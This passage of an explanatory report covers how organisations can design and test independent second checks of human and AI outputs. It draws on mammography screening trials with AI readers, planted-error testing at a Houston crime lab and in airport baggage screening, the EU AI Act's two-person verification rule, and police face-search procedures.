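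A dismissed case is still riskier than one that nobody flagged. In Norway, women whose cases were dismissed at the meetings were more than twice as likely to develop an interval cancer as women whom both radiologists had passed. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest tailoring follow-up to each woman. Other organisations could similarly keep a list of disputed outputs they accepted and check those first when new information arrives.

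### One arbitrator or a panel

Cooper and colleagues found that, of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied their data, 13 settled disagreements with a single third reader and 33 with a group of two or more. Some centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, which can remove false alarms that the two readers share.

Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, examined 26 papers and found no evidence for the common expectation that a group misses fewer cancers than one arbitrator. The few direct comparisons conflict. In a Dutch experiment with test cases, consensus led to recall in 74% of cases and arbitration in 53%. In an older British study, consensus led to fewer recalls than arbitration, but programmes that used arbitration found more of the small invasive cancers.

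The effect of a third opinion also varies widely between programmes. Hackney and colleagues report that arbitrators recalled 27% to 50% of the women referred to them, and that arbitration cut recalls by 18% to 41% compared with recalling every woman either reader had flagged. The largest reduction came from a four-month study with one arbitrator who had more than 30 years' experience. A manager can't assume they will get the same results as another organisation, particularly if those results depend on one unusually skilled person.

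Panels also let people learn from difficult cases. That may justify a meeting, but a single arbitrator could decide the case first, and the group could discuss it later, when the outcome is known.

### Discussion compared with pooled answers

Partners in a joint check have no earlier judgements to compare, unlike the Norwegian radiologists, who recorded their scores before they met. Géraldine Jeckeln, Alice O'Toole and colleagues tested whether working jointly makes people more accurate. In their experiment, described in *Study looks at collaboration, facial recognition* (Fontenot, 2018), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, on a scale from 1 (sure it's the same person) to 5 (sure it's not).

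Ninety-six students judged half of the 84 pairs of photographs alone and half with a partner. The researchers also averaged the two partners' separate answers. They measured accuracy as the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen matching pair as more alike than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.86 alone and 0.91 with a partner. Averaging did about as well as working together, and the small difference between these two methods could be due to chance.

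Jeckeln and O'Toole attribute the gain to differences in what people notice. One person may look at the eyes and mouth while another looks at the shape of the face. If both used exactly the same information, a pair would do no better than its better member.

In this experiment, the more accurate partner usually had more influence on the joint answer. That is reassuring, but the participants were students with no jobs or reputations at stake. At work, the more senior person may prevail instead. Hackney and colleagues cite research on groups in which one reader dominates or people say what they think others want to hear. One research team in their review kept readers from discussing disagreements so that no reader could overrule another.

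A joint check can therefore be as accurate as pooling two answers, but it records much less information. The organisation can't tell how often the two people would have disagreed, pick out disputed cases for a third person, or estimate how far the checkers' errors overlap. If one partner notices an error and the other talks them out of it, the file shows only agreement. In Norway, almost a quarter of the cancers found at screening had a normal score from one of the radiologists, and a joint check would not have recorded those disagreements.

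Two checkers who record their answers before talking can settle a disagreement either by discussing it or by averaging their answers. If one examiner gives a 1 and the other a 4 on the face-matching scale, where lower scores favour a match, the average of 2.5 leans slightly towards a match, whereas a "yes" and a "no" would cancel out. An organisation can move the cut-off, for example by requiring an average of 1.5 or lower before anyone acts on a match that could lead to an arrest. Averaging suits routine cases with a clear scale. It does not help when one person has noticed a decisive fact, such as a wrong date of birth, because the average would give that person's answer only half the weight.

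Accuracy rose further when Jeckeln and colleagues combined more people's separate answers, peaking close to perfection with eight people. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, found that following the majority was the best way to combine answers in all three of their tests. An organisation with only one qualified person could ask that person to judge the same pair several times. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, found that combining one person's three answers improved accuracy, though combining different people's answers helped more. Spreading the three attempts over three weeks did not help further.

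### When people disagree with a machine

When software is one of the checkers, a person or panel has to settle its disagreements with people. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, shows how differently panels can treat flags from software and flags from people. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a flag from any of the three led to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for every combination of flags, and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* adds the number of women in most groups.

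| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Share the panel recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall women flagged by one radiologist as women flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI. The trial's researchers suggest that panels relied less on the AI than on a colleague, and that this could hide some of the AI's benefit.

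Selection alone could produce part of this pattern. If a panel recalled the worst 5% of one pile of mammograms and the worst 14% of another, equally suspicious pile, it would find a higher rate of cancer among the women recalled from the first pile because it had been stricter with that pile.

Strictness could explain most of the gap between 22% and 3.4%, but not all of it. If the panels had recalled 14.2% of the women whom only the AI flagged, they would have recalled 268 instead of 86. If none of the extra 182 had cancer, 19 of the 268, or about 7%, would have had it. The remaining difference, 19 cancers against nine in two groups of almost equal size, could be due to chance.

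The groups also depend on what the other checkers decided. When only one radiologist flags a woman, neither the AI nor the other radiologist has flagged her. If the AI detects most cancers, few will remain in that group. This would explain why even women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI rarely had cancer. When only the AI flags a woman, two radiologists have seen nothing suspicious, so a panel of radiologists may well see nothing either. The researchers accept that signs flagged only by the AI may have been less obvious.

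The table can't show whether the panels dismissed too many of the AI's flags. That depends on how many of the 1,800 women sent home after a flag from the AI alone later had cancer, compared with the 1,595 sent home after a flag from one radiologist. The researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. Panels found 18 cancers among the 623 women they recalled whom one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, compared with 19 among the 86 recalled on the AI's flag alone. Panels might be able to recall fewer women if they gave more weight to the AI's failure to flag someone.

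### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared reading by two humans with reading by one human and Google's AI, using old mammograms from two London centres. The researchers knew which women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, so they could see what happened to cancers that the software flagged first. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated in pairs, following each centre's usual rules.

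| | Two human readers: flagged, then recalled | One human reader and AI: flagged, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers found at the original screening | 352, then 326 | 349, then 325 |
| 371 cancers found later | 51, then 21 | 124, then 31 |
| Women without cancer | 8.7%, then 3.5% | 11.8%, then 3.2% |

The comparison in the first row is biased towards the human readers, because the programme found those cancers after at least one of them had flagged the women. In the second row, the readers with the AI flagged 73 more of the cancers that surfaced later, but after arbitration the advantage was only ten. There were also slightly fewer false alarms after arbitration with the AI than without it. Overall, sensitivity and specificity with the AI were at least as good as with two people, within the margin the researchers had set.

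Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. They also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged, so they removed about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many of the 93 cancers a person could have recognised at the time. The programme found 13 of them at the original screening, and the other 80 were found later.

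Warren and colleagues checked where the AI had placed its marks for 84 of these women. In 36 cases, it had not marked the cancer. The arbitrators may have been right to reject the spot it did mark, and further tests on that spot might not have found the cancer. In 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and in most of the rest it had marked the cancer along with other places. Arbitrators had more reason to take these marks seriously, but the extra ones may have distracted them or made the AI seem unreliable.

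The arbitrators could also look at earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. A spot that looks unchanged after three years is less worrying. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. The readers knew the AI did not use earlier images, and 12 of the 21 who answered a survey considered it unreliable when such images existed. The readers also could not see the AI's scores, which might have helped them separate strong flags from weak ones.

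We can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage disappeared because arbitrators distrusted the AI. They looked at the mammograms before they saw its marks, but made their decision only at the end, so nobody knows whether the marks changed their minds. The earlier experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, in which second readers corrected software more often than they corrected a colleague, is better evidence that the source of a reading matters.

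Arbitrators' workload limits the use of software as a checker. When the AI replaced the second reader in the London study, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that reviewed every recall. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study covering more centres, found a 60% increase in arbitration readings and a 32% fall in total reading time. These savings could be hard to achieve where only a few senior people are qualified to arbitrate.

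A more selective software setting can reduce the number of extra reviews. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI sent 1,345 women for an additional review by senior readers, who recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. A stricter setting would have sent 896 women and still flagged ten of the 11 cancers. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, and the readers dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms. The speed suggests that the extra work was manageable, but it doesn't show that the reviews were careful, because a reader who dismissed the AI's flags out of habit would also be quick.

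### A procedure that keeps both judgements

These findings support a procedure in which people can learn from each other without losing their original judgements. The following steps are a suggestion based on the evidence, which an organisation could adapt:

1. Each checker records a decision, a confidence rating and the evidence for it. The software locks both records before either person can see the other's.
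2. If the decisions differ, a coordinator gives each checker the other's evidence without the conclusion, the confidence rating or the name. In a fingerprint case, this might be a list of features and their positions. Each checker looks again at the places the other has pointed out and writes down what they see.
3. The coordinator reveals both positions, and the checkers discuss why they differ. The more junior person speaks first.
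4. Each person records a final decision separately. Anyone who has changed their mind names the evidence that persuaded them.
5. If they still disagree, the case goes to a third person, who examines the original material and records a judgement before seeing either decision.

Stating reasons before positions makes it harder for one person to win by rank or confidence alone. The reasons can still reveal a position, since a list of differences between two fingerprints suggests an exclusion, but they direct attention to something both people can inspect. A colleague can check a reason such as "the ridge ends here, but continues in the other print", but not "it just doesn't look right".

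Checkers can settle some disagreements without discussion by returning to the source. If two people extract data from a report and one types 412 while the other types 421, they should check the report and correct the mistake. If both numbers appear there, the report is ambiguous, and the pair needs a rule for which figure to use. They should then apply that rule to earlier entries too, because they may have agreed on the wrong figure elsewhere. Hackney and colleagues used a similar approach to select papers for their review. Two reviewers screened the papers separately, and when they disagreed about five of the summaries, they decided from the full texts. A third reviewer was available for disputes about the full texts, but there were none.

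When software is one of the parties, the panel can receive its output as a separate locked record. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists gave their own readings before seeing the AI's results at the consensus meeting. A panel could also record one decision before opening the AI's marks and another afterwards. That would have shown whether the London arbitrators had seen the cancers themselves and then dismissed them, or had never noticed them despite the marks.

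A record of who changed their mind, and why, can reveal problems that the final decisions don't show. Suppose a junior checker and a senior colleague disagree 100 times and the junior gives way 90 times. The senior may be the better checker, or the junior may be reluctant to argue. If later evidence shows that the junior was right in 30 of those 90 cases, the pair are overturning correct judgements when they discuss them, and future disagreements between them should go straight to a third person. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, recommend blind double reading partly for this kind of insight into how individual readers perform.

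The full procedure takes time, so an organisation may want to reserve it for disagreements with serious consequences. For the rest, it could apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting the output if either person flags it. It should still keep both original decisions, because they are easy to store and nobody can reconstruct them later.

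## Testing whether the second check finds errors

An organisation can use stored decisions to count how often its two checkers disagree, but a low count may mean that both are right or that the second is copying the first. Good and poor second checks can also produce the same disagreement rate. Suppose a first checker approves 9,350 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and the second checker objects to 40 of the 9,350, or 0.4%. The second checker may have caught all 40 errors, or caught only two and objected to 38 correct outputs.

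One second checker caught 100% of the errors the first checker missed and the other caught 5%, but the two would look the same in everyday records.

### Forty useful cases in 10,000

In the running example of 10,000 outputs, the first checker misses 40 errors, and only those 40 can show how often the second checker catches errors. Suppose a complete review later finds all 40, of which the second checker missed 24. The estimated miss rate is then 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 75%, so the second checker may be catching only a quarter of the errors that reach it or more than half.

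The result is precise enough to rule out the 20% miss rate of a fully independent checker, but not to manage the check from year to year. If the miss rate fell to 45% over the next 10,000 outputs after retraining, the drop could still be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to ±10 percentage points would take about 92 misses, or 23,000 outputs, and someone would have to find every miss among them.

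### Planting known errors

A planted error is an output that the organisation knows to be wrong and slips into ordinary work. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, lists a version of this among its options for testing people who review AI decisions. It calls the exercise "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. For a second check, the test could run as follows:

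1. Collect wrong outputs whose right answer is certain, preferably ones that first checkers have missed in the past.
2. Give each one the paperwork of an ordinary case. For an open check, this includes an approval from a first checker who has agreed to the use of their name.
3. Send them straight to second checkers, mixed with correct outputs that staff have prepared in the same way.
4. Intercept every planted case before anyone acts on it.
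5. Count the planted errors that second checkers catch and the planted correct outputs that they reject.

Sending planted errors straight to the second checkers solves the sample-size problem. If 100 planted errors went through the first checker, that checker would stop about 80 and the second would see only 20. If the second checkers receive all 100, the confidence interval narrows to about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate.

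Errors that get past a first checker are harder to spot than average, so a test that plants a random selection of errors would overstate how well the second check works. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, a blind second checker missed 20% of all errors but 31% of those that the first had let through. An organisation with no stock of past misses can show candidate errors to several first checkers and plant the ones that at least one of them approves.

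### Test cases at a Houston crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began planting test cases in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents names and offences, prepares the evidence and submits it as if a police officer had sent it. The target was 5% of each section's monthly casework. By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 cases. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

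Small details gave the tests away. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it, and one examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". Analysts who spotted a test received a gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test paid a dollar. Analysts had to explain their suspicions, which helped the division make later tests more convincing.

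The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory, but one test showed that a second check had failed. The form for a package of drugs had a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. A supervisor should have seen the tick and created the request, and the analyst should have confirmed that the request existed, but neither did. The laboratory responded by having a third person look for the tick.

The results for firearms show why a test of the whole process may reveal little about the second check. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. Among 558 determinations with a known answer, examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, though they answered "inconclusive" in 225 (40.3%). Each result was the agreed opinion of two examiners, and the second had no errors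 to catch if the first made none.

In one of these cases, the first examiner found two bullets inconclusive and the second correctly concluded that they came from the same gun. After discussion, they agreed on "inconclusive". The section manager thought this reasonable because the bullets were distorted. But a laboratory that scored only the agreed answer would not learn that the second examiner had been right.

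Planted cases can also uncover failures that no second checker could correct. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarises a test in which the Houston laboratory planted 376 fingerprints in 144 cases. Examiners made no wrong identifications and missed only two matches when the database search had returned the right person. But the right person appeared among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, and a second checker can't confirm a match that the software doesn't show.

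### Planted images in airport baggage

Many airports plant errors continuously. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether the item was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. The study concerns individual officers, not second checks, but it shows how many planted errors an organisation needs to compare its checkers. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers. Buser and colleagues recommend at least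 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone, which took an average of 214 images. Towards the end of the study, officers detected so many of the threats that their scores bunched together, and even a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images.

Officers who found more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But the detection rate in those tests was 79%, lower than for the planted images.

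Artificial-looking images probably explain little of such a gap. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that in about one image in six the planted item lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it. They estimate that this raised an airport's detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out bags with little in them lowered the rate by about ten points. Making planted errors too easy to find is therefore a bigger concern than small flaws in their appearance.

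### Recognised tests and frequent errors

People may behave differently when they recognise a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports a reanalysis of the Houston firearms data in which examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which lets them avoid a definite mistake. The figure is tentative because only three of the 11 examiners had recognised tests, other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation.

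Checkers can also look better than they are when they recognise a test. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, compared covert tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff. At passenger checkpoints, the local testers recorded higher detection rates. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognised tests because the testers always used the same bag. The security agency had concluded in 2015 that some of its earlier pass rates were probably too high and, according to GAO, hired a contractor to run independent tests.

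Planting too many errors distorts the test in a different way, because people find more when they expect to find something. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than when six of them read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer.

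In the running example, one approved output in 234 is wrong. Adding 100 planted errors to 9,350 approved outputs would raise the error rate to about one in 68, whereas spreading them over five times as many outputs would raise it only to about one in 156. Airports deliberately increase the number of threats that officers see, partly to keep the officers alert. An organisation that plants errors permanently may gain the same benefit, but one that stops after a short test shouldn't expect the measured catch rate to last.

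### Assigning blind and open checks at random

A randomised comparison shows whether second checkers are following the first decision. It uses real cases, so nobody has to invent errors:

1. After the first checker has decided, software assigns each case at random to a blind or an open second check. The first checker never learns which.
2. The same second checkers do both kinds, with the same time and materials.
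3. The organisation compares how often they disagree with the first checker's approvals under each method, and separately how often they disagree with rejections.
4. An expert who doesn't know the method decides who was right in each disagreement.

The two comparisons must stay separate because people may copy one kind of decision but not the other, as the English radiologists did with recalls. Approvals outnumber rejections by about 14 to one in the running example, so a combined rate could hide heavy copying of rejections. If rejected outputs don't normally get a second check, the organisation can give a sample of them one during the test.

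This comparison uses every case, not just the 40 misses. Suppose the 9,350 approvals are split equally, and second checkers disagree with 5.3% under blind checking and 4% under open checking. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points, which is good evidence of copying. It doesn't show that copying lets errors through, since the disagreements missing under open checking may all have been false alarms. The expert's decisions help to show whether it does, but each group would contain only about 20 first-checker misses.

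Houston's records suggest what such a trial might find. Second firearms examiners normally see the first conclusion, and in the planted cases they almost always agreed with it. Hundl and colleagues report that when the laboratory hid the first conclusion in 40 checks, the second examiner reached a different one in eight. But managers chose which cases to check blind and may have picked difficult ones. Assigning cases at random would remove that doubt, though the examiners would still know when a check was blind.

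### Auditing what both checkers approved

Neither of these tests finds the real errors that got past both people. For that, an expert has to re-examine approved cases:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs that both checkers approved.
2. Mix in rejected outputs and a few planted errors, so that the expert can't assume that every case has passed.
3. Have the expert work from the original material, without either checker's decision, and use any evidence that has appeared since.
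4. Estimate from the sample how many errors remain among all the outputs that both approved.
5. Divide the number of errors the second checker caught by that number plus the estimated number remaining.

An audit's weakness is that surviving errors are rare. In the example, the second checker catches 16 of the 40 misses and lets 24 through. If the second checker also raises false alarms at the usual 5%, both checkers approve about 8,870 outputs, of which one in 370 is wrong. An audit of 500 would find no errors about a quarter of the time. Even if it found none, up to about 53 of the 8,870 could still be wrong, in which case the second checker would have caught only 23% of the first checker's misses.

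An organisation can get more from the same effort by auditing a larger share of risky cases, such as those with low confidence ratings, and a smaller share of the rest. It must then weight each result by the number of cases it represents. The planted errors provide a measure of how much the expert misses. If the expert catches only 80% of them, the true number of surviving errors is probably about a quarter higher than the audit estimate.

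### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Organisations can use ordinary records to decide where to test first. The ICO advises them to log each time a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. A similar log for second checks would show most of the patterns in this table.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Very short decision times | The cases are easy or the checker is experienced | See whether the checker opened the source, and plant errors among similar cases |
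| Wording identical to the first checker's | Both use a template or standard phrases | Look for copied typing errors or wrong page numbers |
| Second checkers change their decisions only towards the first checker's | The first checker is more skilled | Use later evidence to see who was right before the change |
| Second checkers only ever overturn rejections | They receive only rejected outputs | Send them a sample of approvals |
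| No objections for months | Few errors reach the second checker | Plant errors that other first checkers have missed |
| Agreement as high on hard cases as on easy ones | First checkers consult a specialist about hard cases | Compare blind and open checks on hard cases |

Short decision times deserve particular attention where errors are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* summarises research in which people looking for rare targets inspected less of the image before giving up, so they decided faster and missed more targets. A checker can start doing this without copying a colleague or intending to be less careful.

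Like agreement rates, these signs make poor performance targets. A checker can wait a minute before clicking "approve", reword a colleague's note or raise a trivial objection once a week, and the log will look better even though the check has not improved.

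## Choosing a design for a given task

Tests can show that a second check is failing, and sometimes it fails because the organisation chose the wrong kind of check. Blind, open and joint checks suit different tasks, mainly because tasks differ in what the second person needs to see.

A blind check suits a judgement that a checker can repeat from the raw evidence, such as whether two fingerprints match or a scan shows a tumour. It is most valuable when the evidence is so ambiguous that a colleague's opinion could change what the checker sees. The answers must also be in a form that a coordinator can compare.

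An open check suits work in which the reasoning matters as much as the answer. Suppose software has calculated the load on a bridge in 40 steps and an engineer has approved the result. A second engineer who repeated the work blind might get a different total without learning which step caused the difference, and couldn't question the assumptions about traffic. An open check also suits a search for gaps in a case file, because the reviewer has to read the file to tell what is missing.

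The U.S. Department of Energy defines verification as checking that something conforms to established criteria, which normally come from a procedure or checklist. Written criteria are particularly useful in an open check because they let the reviewer compare the work with something other than a colleague's opinion. If a calculation takes only a minute, though, a blind recalculation is the better choice because it adds little work.

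A joint check suits an irreversible action, because a later check would come too late to prevent the damage. It also suits a setting that a later check would disturb. The Department of Energy gives the example of a throttle valve, which controls flow by staying partly open. A verifier may have to watch the operator set it, presumably because measuring the opening afterwards could mean moving the valve. Even then, both people should first identify the valve independently.

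One task can need all three designs. When software reads a large invoice, two clerks can each type the total without seeing the other's figure. A manager can then review the argument that the contract covers the work. Just before an irrevocable bank transfer, two people can each find the account number in the original documents and then confirm it together on the payment screen.

### When a second person is worth the cost

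The Department of Energy does not want sites to verify every component. A site may exempt a component if setting it wrongly would not affect the system, or if an operator would notice the mistake at once. It may also exempt a component if the check would expose the verifier to significant radiation or hazardous material, but it should then find another way to check. A supervisor should approve every exemption.

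A valve's position light is not enough to justify an exemption from a second check. A software confidence score deserves the same caution, because it comes from the system being checked.

When a site takes one of two redundant safety pumps out of service, the guide calls for someone to check that the remaining pump is ready to run, because it no longer has a backup. A second check of automated output is likewise worth most when no later step would catch an error.

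The running example gives an idea of the price. The second checker examines 9,350 approved outputs, which at five minutes each takes about 780 hours. An independent second checker catches 32 errors, or one for every 24 hours of work. At r = 0.5, the second checker catches 16, or one for every 49 hours. Each error caught also brings about 15 false alarms. For an independent checker, the check therefore pays if:

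harm from one error > cost of 24 hours' work + cost of 15 false alarms

The organisation could also spend those 780 hours on the first check. If more time cut the first checkers' miss rate from 20% to 10%, they would catch 20 more errors. That is fewer than an independent second checker would catch but more than a dependent one would. An organisation that can't keep its checkers independent may therefore do better with one careful check.

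Another option is to give only the riskiest outputs a second check. Suppose 70% of the wrong outputs are among the 1,000 with the highest risk scores. An independent second checker would then catch about 22 errors in about 70 hours, or roughly one every three hours. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, about the same work would catch only three.

### A trial that removed most second readings

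*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a randomised trial of this kind of selection among about 105,900 women in Swedish breast screening. Half had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, AI software sorted the mammograms into single or double reading and helped the radiologists find cancers. The software scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 had two readers (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

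| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers, from about 93 cases with double reading to 82 with AI-supported reading, could be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was much worse than double reading, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading stayed within that limit. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

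AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports the trial's earlier finding that reading work fell by 44% and 29% more cancers were detected, without more false positives. If the workload consisted only of first and second readings, that reduction would mean that about one woman in eight had a second reader.

The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme with suitable AI software can do without a second reader for most women. It doesn't show that second readers add nothing, because no group had two readers with AI for every woman, or one reader without AI. The results therefore can't separate the effect of removing a reader from the effect of adding AI.

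Other tasks may also lack the features that made the selection work. The score in MASAI estimated how likely a woman was to have cancer, so the second readers read the mammograms most likely to show it. A face-search score measures how alike two images are, and the most dangerous errors are lookalikes with high scores. If a police force trusted high scores and used second checkers only for low ones, only one person would check the most convincing lookalikes.

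Screening programmes can also count the cancers they miss and reverse a change that does harm. Before dropping any second checks, other organisations should make sure their risk scores predict errors in cases with known answers.

### Two people under European law

The law requires a second human check for some systems. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks a person out of a database by their face. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act.

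"Verified and confirmed" suggests that each person must examine the match and agree with it, so a signature without a comparison would not be enough. The authority requirement suggests that a junior employee who can't refuse a match should not be one of the two people. The provision doesn't cover what happens when one person objects. If a third qualified person then confirms the match, that appears to satisfy the wording, because two people have confirmed it.

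Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from the rule only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Even this limited exemption covers fields where a wrong match can cause someone to lose their freedom or their right to stay in a country.

"Separately" can reasonably be read to mean that the second person must be blind to the first one's decision. The word must add something to "two natural persons", and a joint check with one shared conclusion hardly seems separate. Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, and a second person who follows the first offers little protection against that bias.

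The recital, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, suggests otherwise. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may operate the system. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. The recital doesn't mention hiding anything. Under the provision on myctrl.tools' *Article 12.3(d)* page, the logs must identify the people who verified a result, but their names don't show what they could see.

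Official guidance has not settled which design to use. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, calls for a procedure that ensures separate verification by two people but does not mention blinding. It also refers to prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight then in development. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that later guidelines will cover how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The draft adds that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

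On the more likely reading, the law requires two examinations, each with its own record, but allows the second person to know the first result. A blind check would satisfy either reading and should take little more work than a proper open check, since both people have to examine the images anyway. The organisation should log what each person could see when they decided, even though the Act doesn't appear to require it.

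### Second reviewers in police face searches

Some US police forces require a second reviewer. Detroit agreed to its current rules when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested after a face search. Under the settlement, which accompanies the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), an examiner who finds a possible match must corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign. The police department told Michigan Public that its policy included "three independent sign offs" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

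Detroit's sign-off procedure does not require anyone to hide the first examiner's decision from the second, so all three signatures could follow from one opinion. The same settlement is much stricter about hints to witnesses. The officer who shows a witness a set of photographs must not know which one shows the suspect, and must not reveal that the police used face recognition.

The New York police department's *Facial Recognition* (2026) also requires a second look. A specialist compares the candidates with the original photograph, and the investigator on the case looks into the background of a possible match. Other specialists then review the match, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If opinions differ, the supervisor tells staff to keep investigating.

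NYPD's *Patrol Guide* (2020) put the background check before the peer review. Reviewers who learn that a candidate has a record of similar crimes may see a stronger resemblance than they otherwise would. Indiana's policy avoids this problem without adding work by putting the peer review first.

In Britain, the second person may look for other evidence instead of comparing faces. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, describes a trained operator who reviews the list of similar images and passes any match to an investigating officer for further checks. Those checks might show that the person was abroad at the time. They could also turn up evidence that fits the wrong person by coincidence, and they do not replace a second comparison of the images.

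### One complete check for a face match

The following proposed procedure combines these rules with the evidence on independence. Suppose a camera records a robbery, and police search a database of arrest photographs for the robber's face. Five people take part.

| Person | Receives | Does not see | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The request and the full search results | Nothing hidden, but makes no comparison | Edits to the photograph, scores and ranks |
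| First checker | The robbery photograph, then 20 candidates | Scores, ranks, names and case details | Image quality and visible features, then a decision and confidence rating for each candidate |
| Second checker | The same photograph, then six of the candidates | The same items, plus the first checker's name, notes and decision | The same as the first checker |
| Third checker, if the first two disagree | The same six candidates | The same items, plus both earlier decisions | The same as the first checker |
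| Supervisor | The complete file | Nothing hidden | Whether the file is complete and what police may do with the match |

The first two checkers describe the face in the robbery photograph before they open any candidate's picture, as in linear sequential unmasking. The coordinator shuffles the candidates separately for each checker. Checkers can answer "same person", "different person" or "can't tell" for each candidate.

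The second checker's six candidates are the person the first checker chose and the five others that the software ranked highest. Fingerprint laboratories struggle to find convincing decoys, but every face search returns lookalikes. The extra faces also make the second checker look at several candidates before focusing on one, as the U.S. Department of Justice recommends in its best practices for face searches.

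The second checker should also receive the six highest-ranked candidates from some searches in which the first checker rejected every candidate. As in fingerprint verification, including these searches helps to hide the first decision and can recover a match that the first checker missed. Occasional planted errors can test whether the check still works.

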